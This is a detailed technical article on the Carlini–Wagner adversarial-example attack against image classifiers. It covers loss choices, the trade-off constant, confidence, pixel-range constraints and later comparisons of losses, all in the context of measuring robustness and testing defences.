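# The Carlini–Wagner attack: its design, its use in testing defences, and its adaptation to inputs other than images

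## Adversarial examples and the measurement of robustness

The Carlini–Wagner attack is a method for finding adversarial examples, which are inputs changed slightly, or within set rules, so that a machine-learning model gives a wrong output. Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, computer scientists at the University of California, Berkeley, introduced it in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016). The method uses optimisation to look for the input closest to the original that the model gets wrong in a chosen way. Carlini and Wagner designed it for image classifiers and used it to break defensive distillation, a leading defence at the time. It became a standard test of robustness, and other researchers later adapted its components to particular defences and to audio, text and program files.

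### Classifiers and their errors

A classifier assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. For a greyscale image, the input is a list of pixel intensities, each between 0 and 1. A neural network passes this list through a series of layers to produce one score, called a logit, for each class. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing by the sum of the results, so logits of 2, 1 and 0 become probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The network's answer is the class with the highest probability, which is always the class with the highest logit.

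Training relies on a loss, a number that grows as the network's answers get worse. A common choice is cross-entropy, which for a single image is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gives to the right class. The gradient of the loss shows how fast the loss changes with each parameter, and training uses it to move the parameters in the direction that lowers the loss. An attacker can instead keep the parameters fixed and compute the gradient with respect to the pixels, which shows which ones to brighten or darken to push the network towards a mistake.

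Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues named adversarial examples in *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013). They altered photographs by amounts a person could hardly see, and AlexNet, a well-known image network, labelled every altered picture shown in the paper "ostrich". Random noise does far less damage. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, noise with a standard deviation of 1 made the images barely readable, yet the classifier still got 51% of them right. Adversarial changes with a standard deviation of about 0.06 reduced its accuracy to zero. Many of the examples also fooled networks trained separately, some on different data, an effect now called transfer. In the tutorial *Lipschitz Thinking* (2026), Brau, Piras and colleagues, who include Battista Biggio, credit Biggio's earlier group with independently finding the same weakness and also framing it as a minimisation problem.

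A targeted attack tries to make the network choose one particular wrong class, such as reading a 3 as an 8, while an untargeted attack accepts any wrong class. Any successful targeted attack also succeeds as an untargeted one, so succeeding with a targeted attack is the stronger result for an attack, and resisting untargeted attacks is the stronger result for a defence. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) observes that, for this reason, papers proposing attacks usually run targeted ones, while papers proposing defences usually test against untargeted ones. Some wrong classes lie much closer to a given image than others, so Carlini and Wagner reported results for a random wrong class, the easiest and the hardest.

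Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. A white-box attacker knows the model's parameters and gradients, while a black-box attacker can only query the model. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, recommend white-box tests, reasoning that a model that withstands a fully informed attacker will also withstand a less informed one, but the reverse does not hold. They appeal to Kerckhoffs' principle from cryptography, which holds that a system should remain secure even when the enemy knows how it works.

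### Measuring the size of a change

"Slightly" needs a number. Research on images mostly uses one of three Lp distances. L0 counts the coordinates that differ, L2 is ordinary Euclidean length, and L∞ is the largest change to any single coordinate. Take an image of four pixels with intensities (0.2, 0.5, 0.5, 0.6) and three ways of altering it:

| Change to the four pixels | L0 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|
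| (+0.6, 0, 0, 0) | **1** | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| (0, +0.3, −0.4, 0) | 2 | **0.5** | 0.4 |
| (+0.3, +0.3, +0.3, +0.3) | 4 | 0.6 | **0.3** |

Each of the three changes is the smallest under only one of the three distances. A claim of robustness therefore means little without a stated distance, and an attack built to keep one distance small may make larger changes than necessary when measured by another.

None of the three Lp distances matches human perception exactly, and Carlini and Wagner declined to choose between them. In their 2019 guide, Carlini and colleagues concede that real attackers seldom face a limit of this kind. They defend the distances as a minimum standard because a model that fails against tiny, well-defined changes will almost certainly fail against attackers with more freedom.

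### What a failed attack proves

A classifier is robust at an input, out to a distance ε, if it assigns the same class to every input within ε of it. Robustness evaluations try to find the largest such ε. Sampling a few thousand test images is enough to estimate ordinary accuracy, but worst-case failures can be too rare to find this way, so evaluators have to search for them deliberately. Carlini and colleagues point out that a system that fails once in a billion random trials has less than a 0.1% chance of failing at all in a million trials.

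Suppose the nearest adversarial example to an image lies at an L2 distance of 1.0. An attack that finds one at 1.4 shows that the true distance is at most 1.4. This upper bound holds however crude the attack was, because anyone can run the network on the altered image and check. If a second attack finds nothing within 3.0, that does not show that the true distance is greater than 3.0, because an evaluator cannot tell from the failure alone whether there was no adversarial example to find or the search was poor.

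A lower bound requires a proof that no adversarial example exists within a given distance. Carlini, Katz and colleagues (2017), in *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples*, obtained such proofs with the program Reluplex. They encoded the network and the permitted distance as linear equations and simple constraints. Reluplex then either proved that no input within that distance received the wrong label or returned one that did. They used a binary search over distances to find the true minimum distance to within 0.001.

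Their experiment compared the distances found by the Carlini–Wagner attack with the minimum distances proved by Reluplex. It covered ten MNIST digits with nine wrong targets each, 90 cases in all, on a network with fewer than 100 hidden neurons. Under L∞, Reluplex finished in 38 cases. In those, the attack had found examples at an average distance of 0.042, and the proved minimum averaged 0.038. The averages are close, but in many cases the true minimum was 30% or 40% smaller than the best attack result, because gradient descent had settled in a local minimum. The averages also exclude the 52 unfinished cases, so they may not represent all 90.

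Proving that a network is robust takes a lot of computation. For networks built from the common ReLU unit, which outputs its input when positive and zero otherwise, complete verification is NP-complete, and the running time of every known method can grow exponentially with the size of the network. Tools have improved a great deal since 2017. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes tasks that included image networks with 17 or 19 convolutional layers and a limit of 100 seconds per image. However, the competition's vision transformers had only two or three layers, and the task allowed each pixel to change by just 1/255, one step on the usual brightness scale. Ladner and colleagues still call neural network verification an open problem.

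Proofs of robustness are also limited in scope. They usually cover only particular inputs, and they show that a network's prediction is stable, not that it is correct. Brau and colleagues note that a certificate can be valid even when the network is confidently wrong about an image, in which case it guarantees that the network will stay wrong throughout the image's neighbourhood. For most networks in use, attacks remain the practical way to measure robustness, so the reliability of the measurement depends on the quality of the attack.

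### The 2013 formulation and three faster attacks

Szegedy and colleagues stated the search as a constrained minimisation. Given an image *x* and a target class *l*, find the change *r* that solves:

minimise ‖*r*‖₂ subject to *f*(*x* + *r*) = *l* and *x* + *r* ∈ [0, 1]ᵐ

Here *f* is the classifier and *m* the number of pixels. The second condition keeps every pixel within the valid range. The first is the troublesome one, because a class label jumps from one value to another and gives an optimiser no slope to follow. So they moved it into the objective, as a loss that falls smoothly as the network comes to favour the target:

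minimise *c*·|*r*| + loss(*x* + *r*, *l*) subject to *x* + *r* ∈ [0, 1]ᵐ

The constant *c* sets the weight on distance. A large *c* keeps the change small but may leave the image in its original class, while a small *c* lets the attack succeed with a larger change than it needs. The best value is the largest *c* that still produces the target class (the paper asks for the smallest, which seems to be a slip), and a line search looks for it by solving the problem repeatedly with different values of *c*. Carlini and Wagner later put the constant on the loss instead, so their search is for the smallest value that works.

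For each value of *c*, Szegedy and colleagues used a version of L-BFGS that keeps each coordinate within set limits. L-BFGS is a standard optimiser that estimates a function's curvature from its recent gradients. The procedure would give the exact answer if the loss were convex, but neural networks are not convex, so it is slow and gives only an approximation.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) introduced the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* and designed it to be fast. It computes the gradient of the loss once and moves every pixel by ε in the direction that raises the loss, so the change is *ε*·sign(∇loss). Goodfellow and his colleagues wanted to show that networks behave almost linearly, so that many tiny changes add up to a large effect. A single step made one MNIST network misclassify 89.4% of the altered digits at ε = 0.25.

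*The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2015) introduced the Jacobian-based saliency map attack (JSMA), which tries to alter as few pixels as possible. In each round, it calculates how every pixel affects the score of every class, then changes the pair of pixels that does most to raise the target class's score and lower the others. On MNIST, it reached the chosen target 97.10% of the time and changed 4.02% of the pixels on average.

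DeepFool (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) is an untargeted attack designed mainly for the L2 norm. It approximates the network as linear near the current image, which makes the nearest class boundary flat and gives a simple formula for the distance to it. The attack steps to this approximate boundary and repeats from the new point until the class changes, which usually took fewer than three rounds.

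### Two kinds of measurement

These methods measure robustness in two ways. Minimum-distance attacks, such as L-BFGS, DeepFool and the Carlini–Wagner attack, search for the smallest change that causes an error and give a distance for each image. Fixed-budget attacks, such as FGSM and projected gradient descent, search for the worst error within a set limit on the change, so they give an error rate at that limit. Projected gradient descent, which takes many steps, later became a common test.

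Robust accuracy at any budget could be calculated from the exact minimum distances. If four correctly classified images had minimum distances of 0.5, 1.2, 2.0 and 3.1, an attacker with a budget of 1.5 could defeat the first two, and robust accuracy at that budget would be 50%. Real attacks give only upper bounds on these distances. If an attack found a distance of 1.8 for the second image, measured robust accuracy would be 75%, making the defence look better than it was.

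A network's measured robustness depends on the attack used to measure it. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues tested three attacks on the same MNIST network, dividing the L2 length of the change by that of the image and averaging over the test set. The result was 0.20 for DeepFool and 0.25 for L-BFGS. FGSM, with its step set just large enough to fool the network on 90% of the images, gave 1.0, which means the change was as large as the image itself. FGSM is better suited to L∞ than to L2, so this comparison slightly disadvantages it, but its result was still higher under L∞, at 0.26 compared with 0.10 for DeepFool.

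A defence can make an attack fail without removing the adversarial examples. Developers tune an attack's loss, step size and number of steps on existing models, and a new defence may violate the assumptions behind those settings. An adaptive attack addresses this problem because it is designed after the defence is fully specified, using knowledge of how the defence works. In their 2019 guide, Carlini and colleagues consider tests without such an attack to be of very limited use.

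### The problem in 2016

Before Carlini and Wagner began their work, *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (2015) reported that defensive distillation cut the success rate of attacks from 95.89% to 0.45% on MNIST, and from 87.89% to 5.11% on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs. A follow-up, *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (2016), based its favourable conclusion on tests with FGSM and the Jacobian-based attack. Goodfellow and colleagues had designed FGSM to illustrate a theory about linearity, and the Jacobian-based attack is a greedy search that selects two pixels at a time.

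Earlier work had already provided some evidence that weak tests could mislead. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues gave a CIFAR-10 network extra training on FGSM examples, then measured its robustness with both FGSM and DeepFool. DeepFool showed that the network had become less robust after the first extra pass through the data. FGSM failed to detect this drop and exaggerated the benefit of the training.

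A success rate of 0.45% could mean that almost no adversarial examples remained near the test images, or that the attacks could no longer find them. Carlini and Wagner recognised that an upper bound on robustness may not be useful if it comes from attacks that "fail often", and they set out to build attacks strong enough to distinguish the two cases.

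## The loss function and the constant that weighs it

Carlini and Wagner kept the outline that Szegedy and colleagues had used, a distance plus a weighted loss, and chose each part by experiment. They started from the same problem: find the smallest valid change δ to an image *x* for which the classifier's answer C(*x* + δ) is the target class *t*. In place of that condition on the class, Carlini and Wagner used a function *f* chosen so that:

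C(*x* + δ) = *t* if and only if *f*(*x* + δ) ≤ 0

They then moved *f* into the objective:

minimise D(*x*, *x* + δ) + *c*·*f*(*x* + δ) subject to *x* + δ ∈ [0, 1]ⁿ

Here D is the distance, *n* is the number of pixels and *c* is the trade-off constant, which now multiplies the loss instead of the distance.

A one-dimensional example shows how the two terms interact. Suppose the image can move along only one line, the leading rival class starts 6 logits ahead of the target, and each unit of movement cuts that lead by 2. The target then draws level when the distance moved, δ, reaches 3. Let *f* be the rival's remaining lead, cut off at zero, and let D be the squared distance, so the attack minimises δ² + *c*·max(6 − 2δ, 0). For δ below 3, the slope is 2δ − 2*c*. The minimum lies at δ = *c* if *c* is below 3, which leaves the image short of the boundary, and at δ = 3 if *c* is 3 or more. Without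 the cut-off, the minimum would be at δ = *c* for every *c*, and a constant of 10 would produce a change more than three times as large as necessary.

### Seven candidate losses

Carlini and Wagner tested seven choices of *f*. In the table below, Z stands for the logits and F for the softmax probabilities, "max" runs over every class except the target, and (*a*)⁺ is the larger of *a* and zero. CE is the cross-entropy of the target, −log F_t. Softplus(*a*) = log(1 + *e*ᵃ) is a smooth version of (*a*)⁺, and subtracting log 2 makes it zero at *a* = 0.

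| Loss | Formula as printed | Zero or less when |
|---|---|---|
| f1 | −CE + 1 | F_t is at most 0.37 |
| f2 | (max F_i − F_t)⁺ | the target has the highest probability |
| f3 | softplus(max F_i − F_t) − log 2 | the target has the highest probability |
| f4 | (0.5 − F_t)⁺ | F_t is at least 0.5 |
| f5 | −log(2F_t − 2) | never: the logarithm does not exist |
| f6 | (max Z_i − Z_t)⁺ | the target has the highest logit |
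| f7 | softplus(max Z_i − Z_t) − log 2 | the target has the highest logit |

Two of the printed formulas, f1 and f5, break the paper's condition. The sign in f1 is wrong, because minimising 1 − CE makes the target less likely. Reversing the sign gives CE − 1, but with natural logarithms this would count a target probability of 0.37 as success, even though another class could easily have a higher probability. The corrected form is CE − log 2, which is zero or less exactly when F_t is at least 0.5. In f5, the quantity inside the logarithm can never be positive, because F_t cannot exceed 1. Dropping the "− 2" gives −log(2F_t), which also reaches zero at F_t = 0.5.

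Even after these repairs, f1, f4 and f5 are slightly stricter than the condition requires. They reach zero only when the target class has a probability of 0.5, which guarantees that no other class is more probable, but with ten classes the target can be the most probable at 0.3. The other four losses reach zero exactly when the target is as probable as the most probable other class.

The corrected f1 and f5 are the same function, since −log(2F_t) equals −log F_t − log 2, yet they performed differently in the experiment.

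### The comparison on 1,000 images

Carlini and Wagner ran every loss on 1,000 random MNIST instances. For each one they tried 20 values of *c*, and for each value they ran 10,000 steps of Adam, a standard gradient-based optimiser. They also tried three ways of keeping pixels in the valid range, and the figures here are for the one they adopted, a change of variables. Each cell gives the mean L2 distance, with the success rate in brackets.

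| Loss | Easiest target | Random target | Hardest target |
|---|---|---|---|
| f1 | 2.46 (100%) | 4.35 (100%) | 7.76 (100%) |
| f2 | 4.55 (80%) | 3.22 (44%) | 2.93 (18%) |
| f3 | 4.54 (77%) | 3.47 (44%) | 3.09 (17%) |
| f4 | 5.01 (86%) | 4.03 (55%) | 3.55 (24%) |
| f5 | 1.97 (100%) | 3.58 (100%) | 6.42 (100%) |
| f6 | **1.94** (100%) | **3.47** (100%) | **6.03** (100%) |
| f7 | 1.96 (100%) | 3.53 (100%) | 6.20 (100%) |

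The means cover only successful attacks, so the low distances for f2, f3 and f4 against the hardest target come from the minority of images on which those losses worked. Among the losses that always succeeded, f6 found the closest examples, and f1, the cross-entropy, needed changes 25% to 29% larger. Carlini and Wagner point out that earlier papers had suggested cross-entropy most often, and they call it the worst performer. That ranking makes sense only if one excludes the three probability-based losses that frequently failed.

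The method used to keep pixels valid affected the weak losses greatly and the best ones only slightly. Against a random target, f2 succeeded 44% of the time with the change of variables. Projection, which clips the pixels after every step, raised its success rate to 74% but also raised its mean distance to 15.06. With f6, the attack always succeeded, and the mean distance stayed between 3.41 and 4.11 under all three methods.

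### Why some losses have no good constant

Carlini and Wagner attribute the failures to how the gradient changes along the path from the original image to the adversarial example. They found that the target's logit rises almost linearly along this path, with a correlation above 0.9 on the first 1,000 test images of both MNIST and CIFAR-10. The target's probability therefore follows a logistic curve, nearly flat at the start and steep near the boundary. To move the image at all, the constant *c* has to be larger than about 1 divided by the gradient. They measured an average gradient of 2⁻²⁰, about one millionth, around the original image and 2⁻¹ at the closest adversarial example. A value of *c* large enough to start the search is far too large near its end, where the loss outweighs the distance term and the optimiser moves in whichever direction lowers the loss fastest. When they let *c*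 range from 10⁻¹⁰ to 10¹⁰, f4 needed a value of 10⁶ on average.

The one-dimensional example gives the same result on a smaller scale. With f4 in place of the cut-off lead, and only the target and one rival, gradient descent from the original image stalls unless *c* is above about 75, although 12 would be enough to hold the image at the boundary. If the rival's starting lead is doubled to 12 logits and the target catches up twice as fast, at 4 logits per unit of distance, the boundary stays at a distance of 3, but the two values of *c* become roughly 7,500 and 6. For f6, the constant needed is 3 in the first case and 1.5 in the second, and it stays the same throughout the descent because the slope of the logit difference does not change.

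Carlini and Wagner say that a similar argument applies to f1, but it does not fit the corrected formula. The slope of the target's cross-entropy with respect to the target's logit is F_t − 1, which is close to −1 when the target is improbable, so the gradient is strong at the start. The argument would fit the cross-entropy of the *correct* class, which the paper mentions in its notes under the formulas and which would also explain the minus sign in f1.

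The results for f5 support this reading. The corrected cross-entropy and f7 are identical with two classes, and they stay close with ten whenever one rival class dominates. The f5 distances are close to those for f7, and only 2% to 6% above those for f6. So f5 is probably a better guide than f1 to how targeted cross-entropy performs, and the extra distance in the f1 row probably reflects how Carlini and Wagner computed that loss. Their experiment is strong evidence against f2, f3 and f4, but much weaker against cross-entropy.

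### Searching for the constant

Carlini and Wagner recommend the smallest *c* for which the attack succeeds. To check this for f6 on MNIST, they ran the attack with constants from 0.01 to 100. It rarely succeeded with *c* below 0.1 and always succeeded with *c* above 1, but the changes to the image then grew larger. An oversized constant does no harm in the one-dimensional example because there is only one direction to move in. A real image can change in thousands of directions, and a large *c* sends the first steps in the one that lowers the loss fastest, which may not lead to the nearest adversarial example.

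A binary search finds the smallest working constant by narrowing the range after each success or failure. In the one-dimensional example, if *c* = 1 fails and *c* = 10 succeeds, the search tries 5.5 (success), 3.25 (success) and 2.125 (failure), closing in on 3. Choosing the smallest successful constant approximates the best choice well. In 70% of cases it gave a distance no more than 5% above the distance from the best constant, and in 98% of cases no more than 30% above.

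Trying twenty constants with 10,000 steps each takes 200,000 steps for a single image and target. Many of those steps are unnecessary, as Adam came within 5% of the optimum after 1,000 steps in 92% of cases. Cinà, Rony and colleagues (2024), in *AttackBench*, allowed every attack 2,000 passes through the model, counting forward and backward passes separately. Most implementations of the Carlini–Wagner attack default to 10,000 steps for each value of *c*, so Cinà and colleagues had to try fewer values of *c* and take fewer steps for each.

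### The margin loss and the confidence parameter

For the finished attack, Carlini and Wagner took f6 and replaced its floor of zero with an adjustable one:

*f*(*x*′) = max( max{Z(*x*′)_i : *i* ≠ *t*} − Z(*x*′)_t , −κ )

This is the margin loss. The confidence parameter κ is the lead in logits that the target must reach before the loss stops falling. Take three classes A, B and C, with A the correct class and B the target:

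| Logits of A, B, C | Best rival minus target | Loss with κ = 0 | Loss with κ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7, 2, 1 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| 3, 5, 1 | −2 | 0 | −2 |
| 1, 7, 0 | −6 | 0 | −5 |

In the first row, the attack has not yet succeeded and κ makes no difference. In the second, B leads by 2 logits. With κ = 0 the loss is already flat, so only the distance term still acts, and it pulls the image back towards the original until B is barely ahead. With κ = 5, minimising the loss still increases B's lead. In the third row the lead has passed 5, so the loss is flat for both values of κ and only the distance term acts. A lead of 5 logits means that B's probability is *e*⁵, or about 148, times that of its nearest rival.

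Carlini and Wagner set κ to zero when they wanted the smallest change to the input. Larger values produce examples that are further from the original, and the model misclassifies them with more confidence. They used these examples to study transfer between models.

### What happens on a very confident model

Multiplying every logit by 100 keeps the classes in the same order, so the classifier's decisions do not change, but it can still make an attack fail. The next table shows three losses at the example's starting point, where the logits are 7, 2 and 1. Each cell gives the gradient with respect to those three original logits. An attack multiplies these numbers by the logits' gradients with respect to the pixels to determine how to change the pixels.

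| Loss | Original model | Logits multiplied by 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Margin loss, target B (minimised) | 1, −1, 0 | 100, −100, 0 |
| Cross-entropy of target B (minimised) | 0.991, −0.993, 0.002 | 100, −100, 0 |
| Cross-entropy of correct class A (maximised) | −0.009, 0.007, 0.002 | 0, 0, 0 |

An untargeted attack usually maximises the cross-entropy of the correct class. The gradient of this loss is proportional to the total probability that the model gives to the other classes, which is almost zero when the model is confident. After the multiplication, the true gradient is about 10⁻²¹⁵. The smallest positive number in standard 32-bit arithmetic is about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer rounds the gradient to zero and the attack has no direction to follow. Defensively distilled networks defeated earlier attacks in a similar way.

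The gradient of the target's cross-entropy, by contrast, depends on how far the target's probability is from 1, and that distance is largest when the model is confident in another class. The program must compute the loss from the logits, because if it computes the probability of B first, it gets zero, and the loss becomes infinite. If it uses log Σ*e*^Z − Z_B and subtracts the largest logit before taking exponentials, it gets the correct value of 500. Cross-entropy therefore fails on confident models in untargeted attacks, but in targeted attacks it fails only when the implementation is careless.

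Multiplying a model's logits by 100 makes the margin loss a hundred times larger without changing the direction of its gradient. In the Carlini–Wagner attack, the search for *c* compensates for this, because the smallest constant that works shrinks by the same factor. The confidence parameter does change its meaning, since κ = 5 on the scaled logits corresponds to a lead of only 0.05 on the original scale.

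Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, demonstrated the effect on a published defence for CIFAR-10. They ran projected gradient descent with untargeted cross-entropy, first on the original model and then with the logits divided by 10, 100 and 1,000. On the original model, nearly every entry of the gradient was zero and the attack achieved little. Dividing the logits made the attack far more effective. In their main tests, the same defence kept 79.67% robust accuracy against an attack using untargeted cross-entropy, close to its ordinary accuracy of 81.30%. An attack using differences of logits reduced its robust accuracy to 41.16%.

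A model can become this confident without any defence. Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *Busting the Paper Ballot*, trained ordinary networks to decide whether a voter had filled in a bubble on a ballot. One image produced logits of 49.2 and −48.6, which gave computed probabilities of exactly 1 and 0 and a gradient of zero. Another, with logits of 18.5 and −18.1, still had a usable gradient. On one ResNet-20, the gradient was zero at the first step for all 1,000 bubbles they tried. That network kept 100% robust accuracy against the cross-entropy attack even when the attacker could change every pixel to any value, which is enough to replace one image with another. The same attack with a logit difference as the loss reduced its robust accuracy to zero.

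On a two-class problem, an untargeted attack has the same goal as an attack aimed at the other class, so by the algebra above, minimising the cross-entropy of the other class would also have given Mahmood and colleagues a strong gradient. A related paper, *Analyzing Physical Adversarial Example Threats to Machine Learning in Election Systems* (2026), describes the same remedy. Cross-entropy failed to reduce one vision transformer's accuracy to zero at the largest budget despite extensive tuning, so a plain logit difference replaced it.

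Even without rounding errors, maximising untargeted cross-entropy can miss an adversarial example. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) shows this with a linear classifier that assigns the scores −x₂, −x₁ and x₁ to three classes. The input (0, −1) belongs to the first class. Within an L2 distance of 0.8, cross-entropy is highest at (0, −0.2), where the scores are 0.2, 0 and 0, so the classifier still chooses the first class. At about (0.57, −0.43), the third class scores 0.57 and the first 0.43, which makes this point an adversarial example, but its cross-entropy is 0.92, compared with 0.97 at the maximum. Cross-entropy can rise when several wrong classes become moderately likely, but an attack needs only one of them to score higher than the correct class.

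### The loss inside projected gradient descent

Projected gradient descent, a fixed-budget attack, steps in the direction that raises the loss and, whenever a step leaves the permitted region, returns to the nearest point inside it. There is no distance term, and so no *c* to find. Nor does the loss need a floor, since a larger lead costs the attacker nothing. An untargeted attack of this kind simply maximises the best rival's logit minus that of the correct class *y*:

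max{Z_i : *i* ≠ *y*} − Z_y

Croce and Hein compared this margin loss with cross-entropy on 43 models trained to resist L∞ changes. With the best fixed step size, average robust accuracy was 54.84% under cross-entropy and 50.42% under the margin loss, so changing only the loss reduced apparent robustness by more than four percentage points.

They saw one remaining defect. The margin loss still depends on the scale of the logits, so an extreme rescaling could in principle hide its gradient too. Their difference-of-logits-ratio (DLR) loss divides the scale out:

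DLR(*x*, *y*) = −(Z_y − max{Z_i : *i* ≠ *y*}) / (Z_π1 − Z_π3)

Here Z_π1 and Z_π3 are the largest and third-largest logits. The loss is −5/6 for logits of 7, 2 and 1, and it is the same for 700, 200 and 100. Adding a constant to every logit also leaves it unchanged. While the model classifies the input correctly, the loss lies between −1 and 0, and it becomes positive only after a misclassification. Croce and Hein chose this denominator to favour points where the top two logits are nearly equal and the third is much lower, because the decision is about to change there.

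The ratio needs at least three classes. Mahmood and colleagues' ballots have two, so they kept only the numerator, which leaves the untargeted margin loss. For a chosen target, Croce and Hein use Z_y − Z_t in the numerator and replace Z_π3 with the average of the third- and fourth-largest logits, so that the loss does not become constant.

On the same 43 models, with the best fixed step size, the DLR loss gave an average robust accuracy of 50.47%, almost the same as the margin loss. Its advantage is that it avoids bad failures. Across all the versions of projected gradient descent tested, the margin loss was up to 21 points worse than DLR on individual models and never more than 5 points better. For L2 changes, the choice of loss made little difference.

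Croce and Hein built the targeted form into AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks that runs without tuning. Across 49 models, the DLR component was always less than 12 points behind the best of the four, while the cross-entropy component was up to 89 points behind. Part of this gap comes from targeting, because the DLR attack tried nine target classes in turn and the cross-entropy attack was untargeted. Targeting alone lowered one model's robust accuracy under DLR from 48.41% to 35.93%. On defences that add randomness to the model, cross-entropy did slightly better than DLR.

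### Later comparisons of losses

Cinà and colleagues found a large difference between two implementations of the same attack, Croce and Hein's automatic version of projected gradient descent. They scored each attack by how close it came to the smallest changes that any attack in their benchmark had found, with 100% as the best possible score. On ImageNet, the original code, which used the cross-entropy loss, scored 36.2% under L2 and 39.1% under L∞. A library version that used the DLR loss scored 95.9% and 97%. Cinà and colleagues did not vary the loss on its own, so other differences in the code may have contributed.

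In *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks*, Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2024) held the attack fixed and changed only the loss. They tested 29 of the most robust models on a public leaderboard, all of which had gone through adversarial training (training on adversarial examples). With projected gradient descent, the margin loss gave lower robust accuracy than cross-entropy on 26 of the models and lower than DLR on 28, though the gap with DLR was usually less than a percentage point. Removing the scale of the logits from the loss, as DLR does, therefore brings no visible benefit on models like these.

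Xie and colleagues also proposed their own loss, the highest rival *probability* minus the probability of the correct class. It lowered robust accuracy by 0.03 to 1.56 points more than the best of the other three losses. It is essentially an untargeted f2 without the floor, and f2 was one of the losses that failed so often in 2016. Two differences in setting may explain why it did better here. Projected gradient descent under L∞ uses only the sign of each gradient entry, so a small gradient works as well as a large one until it rounds to zero, and there is no constant to balance. The models are also different, and adversarial training tends to make networks less confident. The result doesn't suggest that the loss would work on a network like the ballot classifier.

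Another approach is to fix cross-entropy itself. *Theoretical Analysis of Relative Errors in Gradient Computations for Adversarial Attacks* (Yu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) studies a loss that divides all the logits by the current lead of the top class over the second before computing cross-entropy. The logits 7, 2 and 1 become 1.4, 0.4 and 0.2, and the correct class's probability falls from 0.99 to 0.60, which keeps the gradient from nearly vanishing. Multiplying the logits by 100 beforehand makes no difference. Unlike the margin loss and DLR, the rescaled loss takes every class into account. Yu and colleagues derive the scaling factor that minimises the effect of rounding errors, and they report that the resulting loss beats cross-entropy, the margin loss and DLR on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. Xie and colleagues' measurements also favour this approach. In plain projected gradient descent,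 an earlier version of the rescaled cross-entropy gave lower robust accuracy than their own probability-based loss on 28 of the 29 models, but was more than 3 points worse on the other, an ImageNet model.

All these losses are used to find adversarial examples, but their values are a poor measure of robustness. Le, Dao and colleagues (2025), in *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error*, prove that ranking models by their worst-case average cross-entropy, margin or DLR loss can reverse their ranking by robust accuracy. With the margin loss, for example, suppose one model classifies every image and every point near it correctly by 0.1 logits, so its average loss is −0.1. A second model is wrong about 99 images out of 100 by 0.01 logits and right about the last by 1,000, so its average loss is about −10. The second model has the lower loss even though its error rate is 99%. Le and colleagues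 also found pairs of trained CIFAR-10 networks that cross-entropy and classification error ranked in opposite orders.

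## Distance, valid pixel values and search in the three attacks

Besides the margin loss and the constant *c*, the attack needs a way to keep every pixel between 0 and 1 and a distance that gradient descent can reduce. Squared L2 distance is smooth and suits gradient descent well, but L0 and L∞ do not, so Carlini and Wagner wrote a separate procedure for each.

### Keeping pixels between 0 and 1

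Most optimisers assume that a variable can take any value, but pixel values must stay within fixed limits. Szegedy and colleagues used a version of L-BFGS with built-in limits. Carlini and Wagner wanted to be free to use other optimisers, so they compared three ways of enforcing the limits.

Projection takes an ordinary step and then moves any pixel outside the range back to the nearest limit:

*x*′ ← min(max(*x*′ + step, 0), 1)

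This can work badly with optimisers that carry information from one step to the next. An optimiser with momentum, for example, adds part of its previous step to the current one. If it moves a pixel from 0.98 to 1.03 and projection puts the pixel back at 1, the stored momentum still points upwards, and the next step starts from a position that the optimiser did not produce.

Clipping inside the objective lets the variable leave the range and clips only the copy that enters the network. The loss becomes:

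*f*(min(max(*x* + δ, 0), 1))

If a pixel's variable rises to 1.2, the network receives 1, and it still receives 1 when the variable falls to 1.1. The loss is flat there, so its gradient is zero even if a darker pixel would help, and the search can get stuck.

The third method, the one Carlini and Wagner adopted, is a change of variables. The optimiser adjusts a new variable *w*, and a formula converts it into a pixel:

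*x*ᵢ + δᵢ = ½(tanh(*w*ᵢ) + 1)

Since tanh ranges from −1 to 1, the pixel value ½(tanh(*w*) + 1) always lies between 0 and 1. Setting *w* to 0 gives a mid-grey pixel of 0.5, while 1 gives 0.88 and 3 gives 0.998. The attack therefore doesn't need to clip pixel values and can use any optimiser.

This method is weakest at the ends of the S. A pixel of value *x* responds to a small change in *w* with a slope of 2*x*(1 − *x*), which is 0.5 for mid-grey and zero for pure black or white. Pure black and white also correspond to infinite values of *w*, so Carlini's program for the L2 attack (2016, *l2_attack.py*) moves every pixel value very slightly towards grey before converting it. A white pixel then starts at *w* ≈ 7.6, where the slope is about a millionth of its value at mid-grey. Such small slopes matter on MNIST, where most pixels are pure black. The Adam optimiser makes up for much of the difference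 by scaling each variable's step by the typical size of its recent gradients. Even so, at the program's step size of 0.01, darkening a white pixel to 0.95 would take roughly 600 steps.

With the best loss, f6, Carlini and Wagner found these mean distances on MNIST:

| Method | Easiest target | Random target | Hardest target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Projection | 1.95 | **3.41** | **5.89** |
| Clipping inside the objective | 2.18 | 4.11 | 7.50 |
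| Change of variables | **1.94** | 3.47 | 6.03 |

Projection and the tanh change of variables gave distances within 3% of each other, so the table gives no reason to prefer tanh to projection. Clipping gave distances 12% to 27% larger than the smaller of the two.

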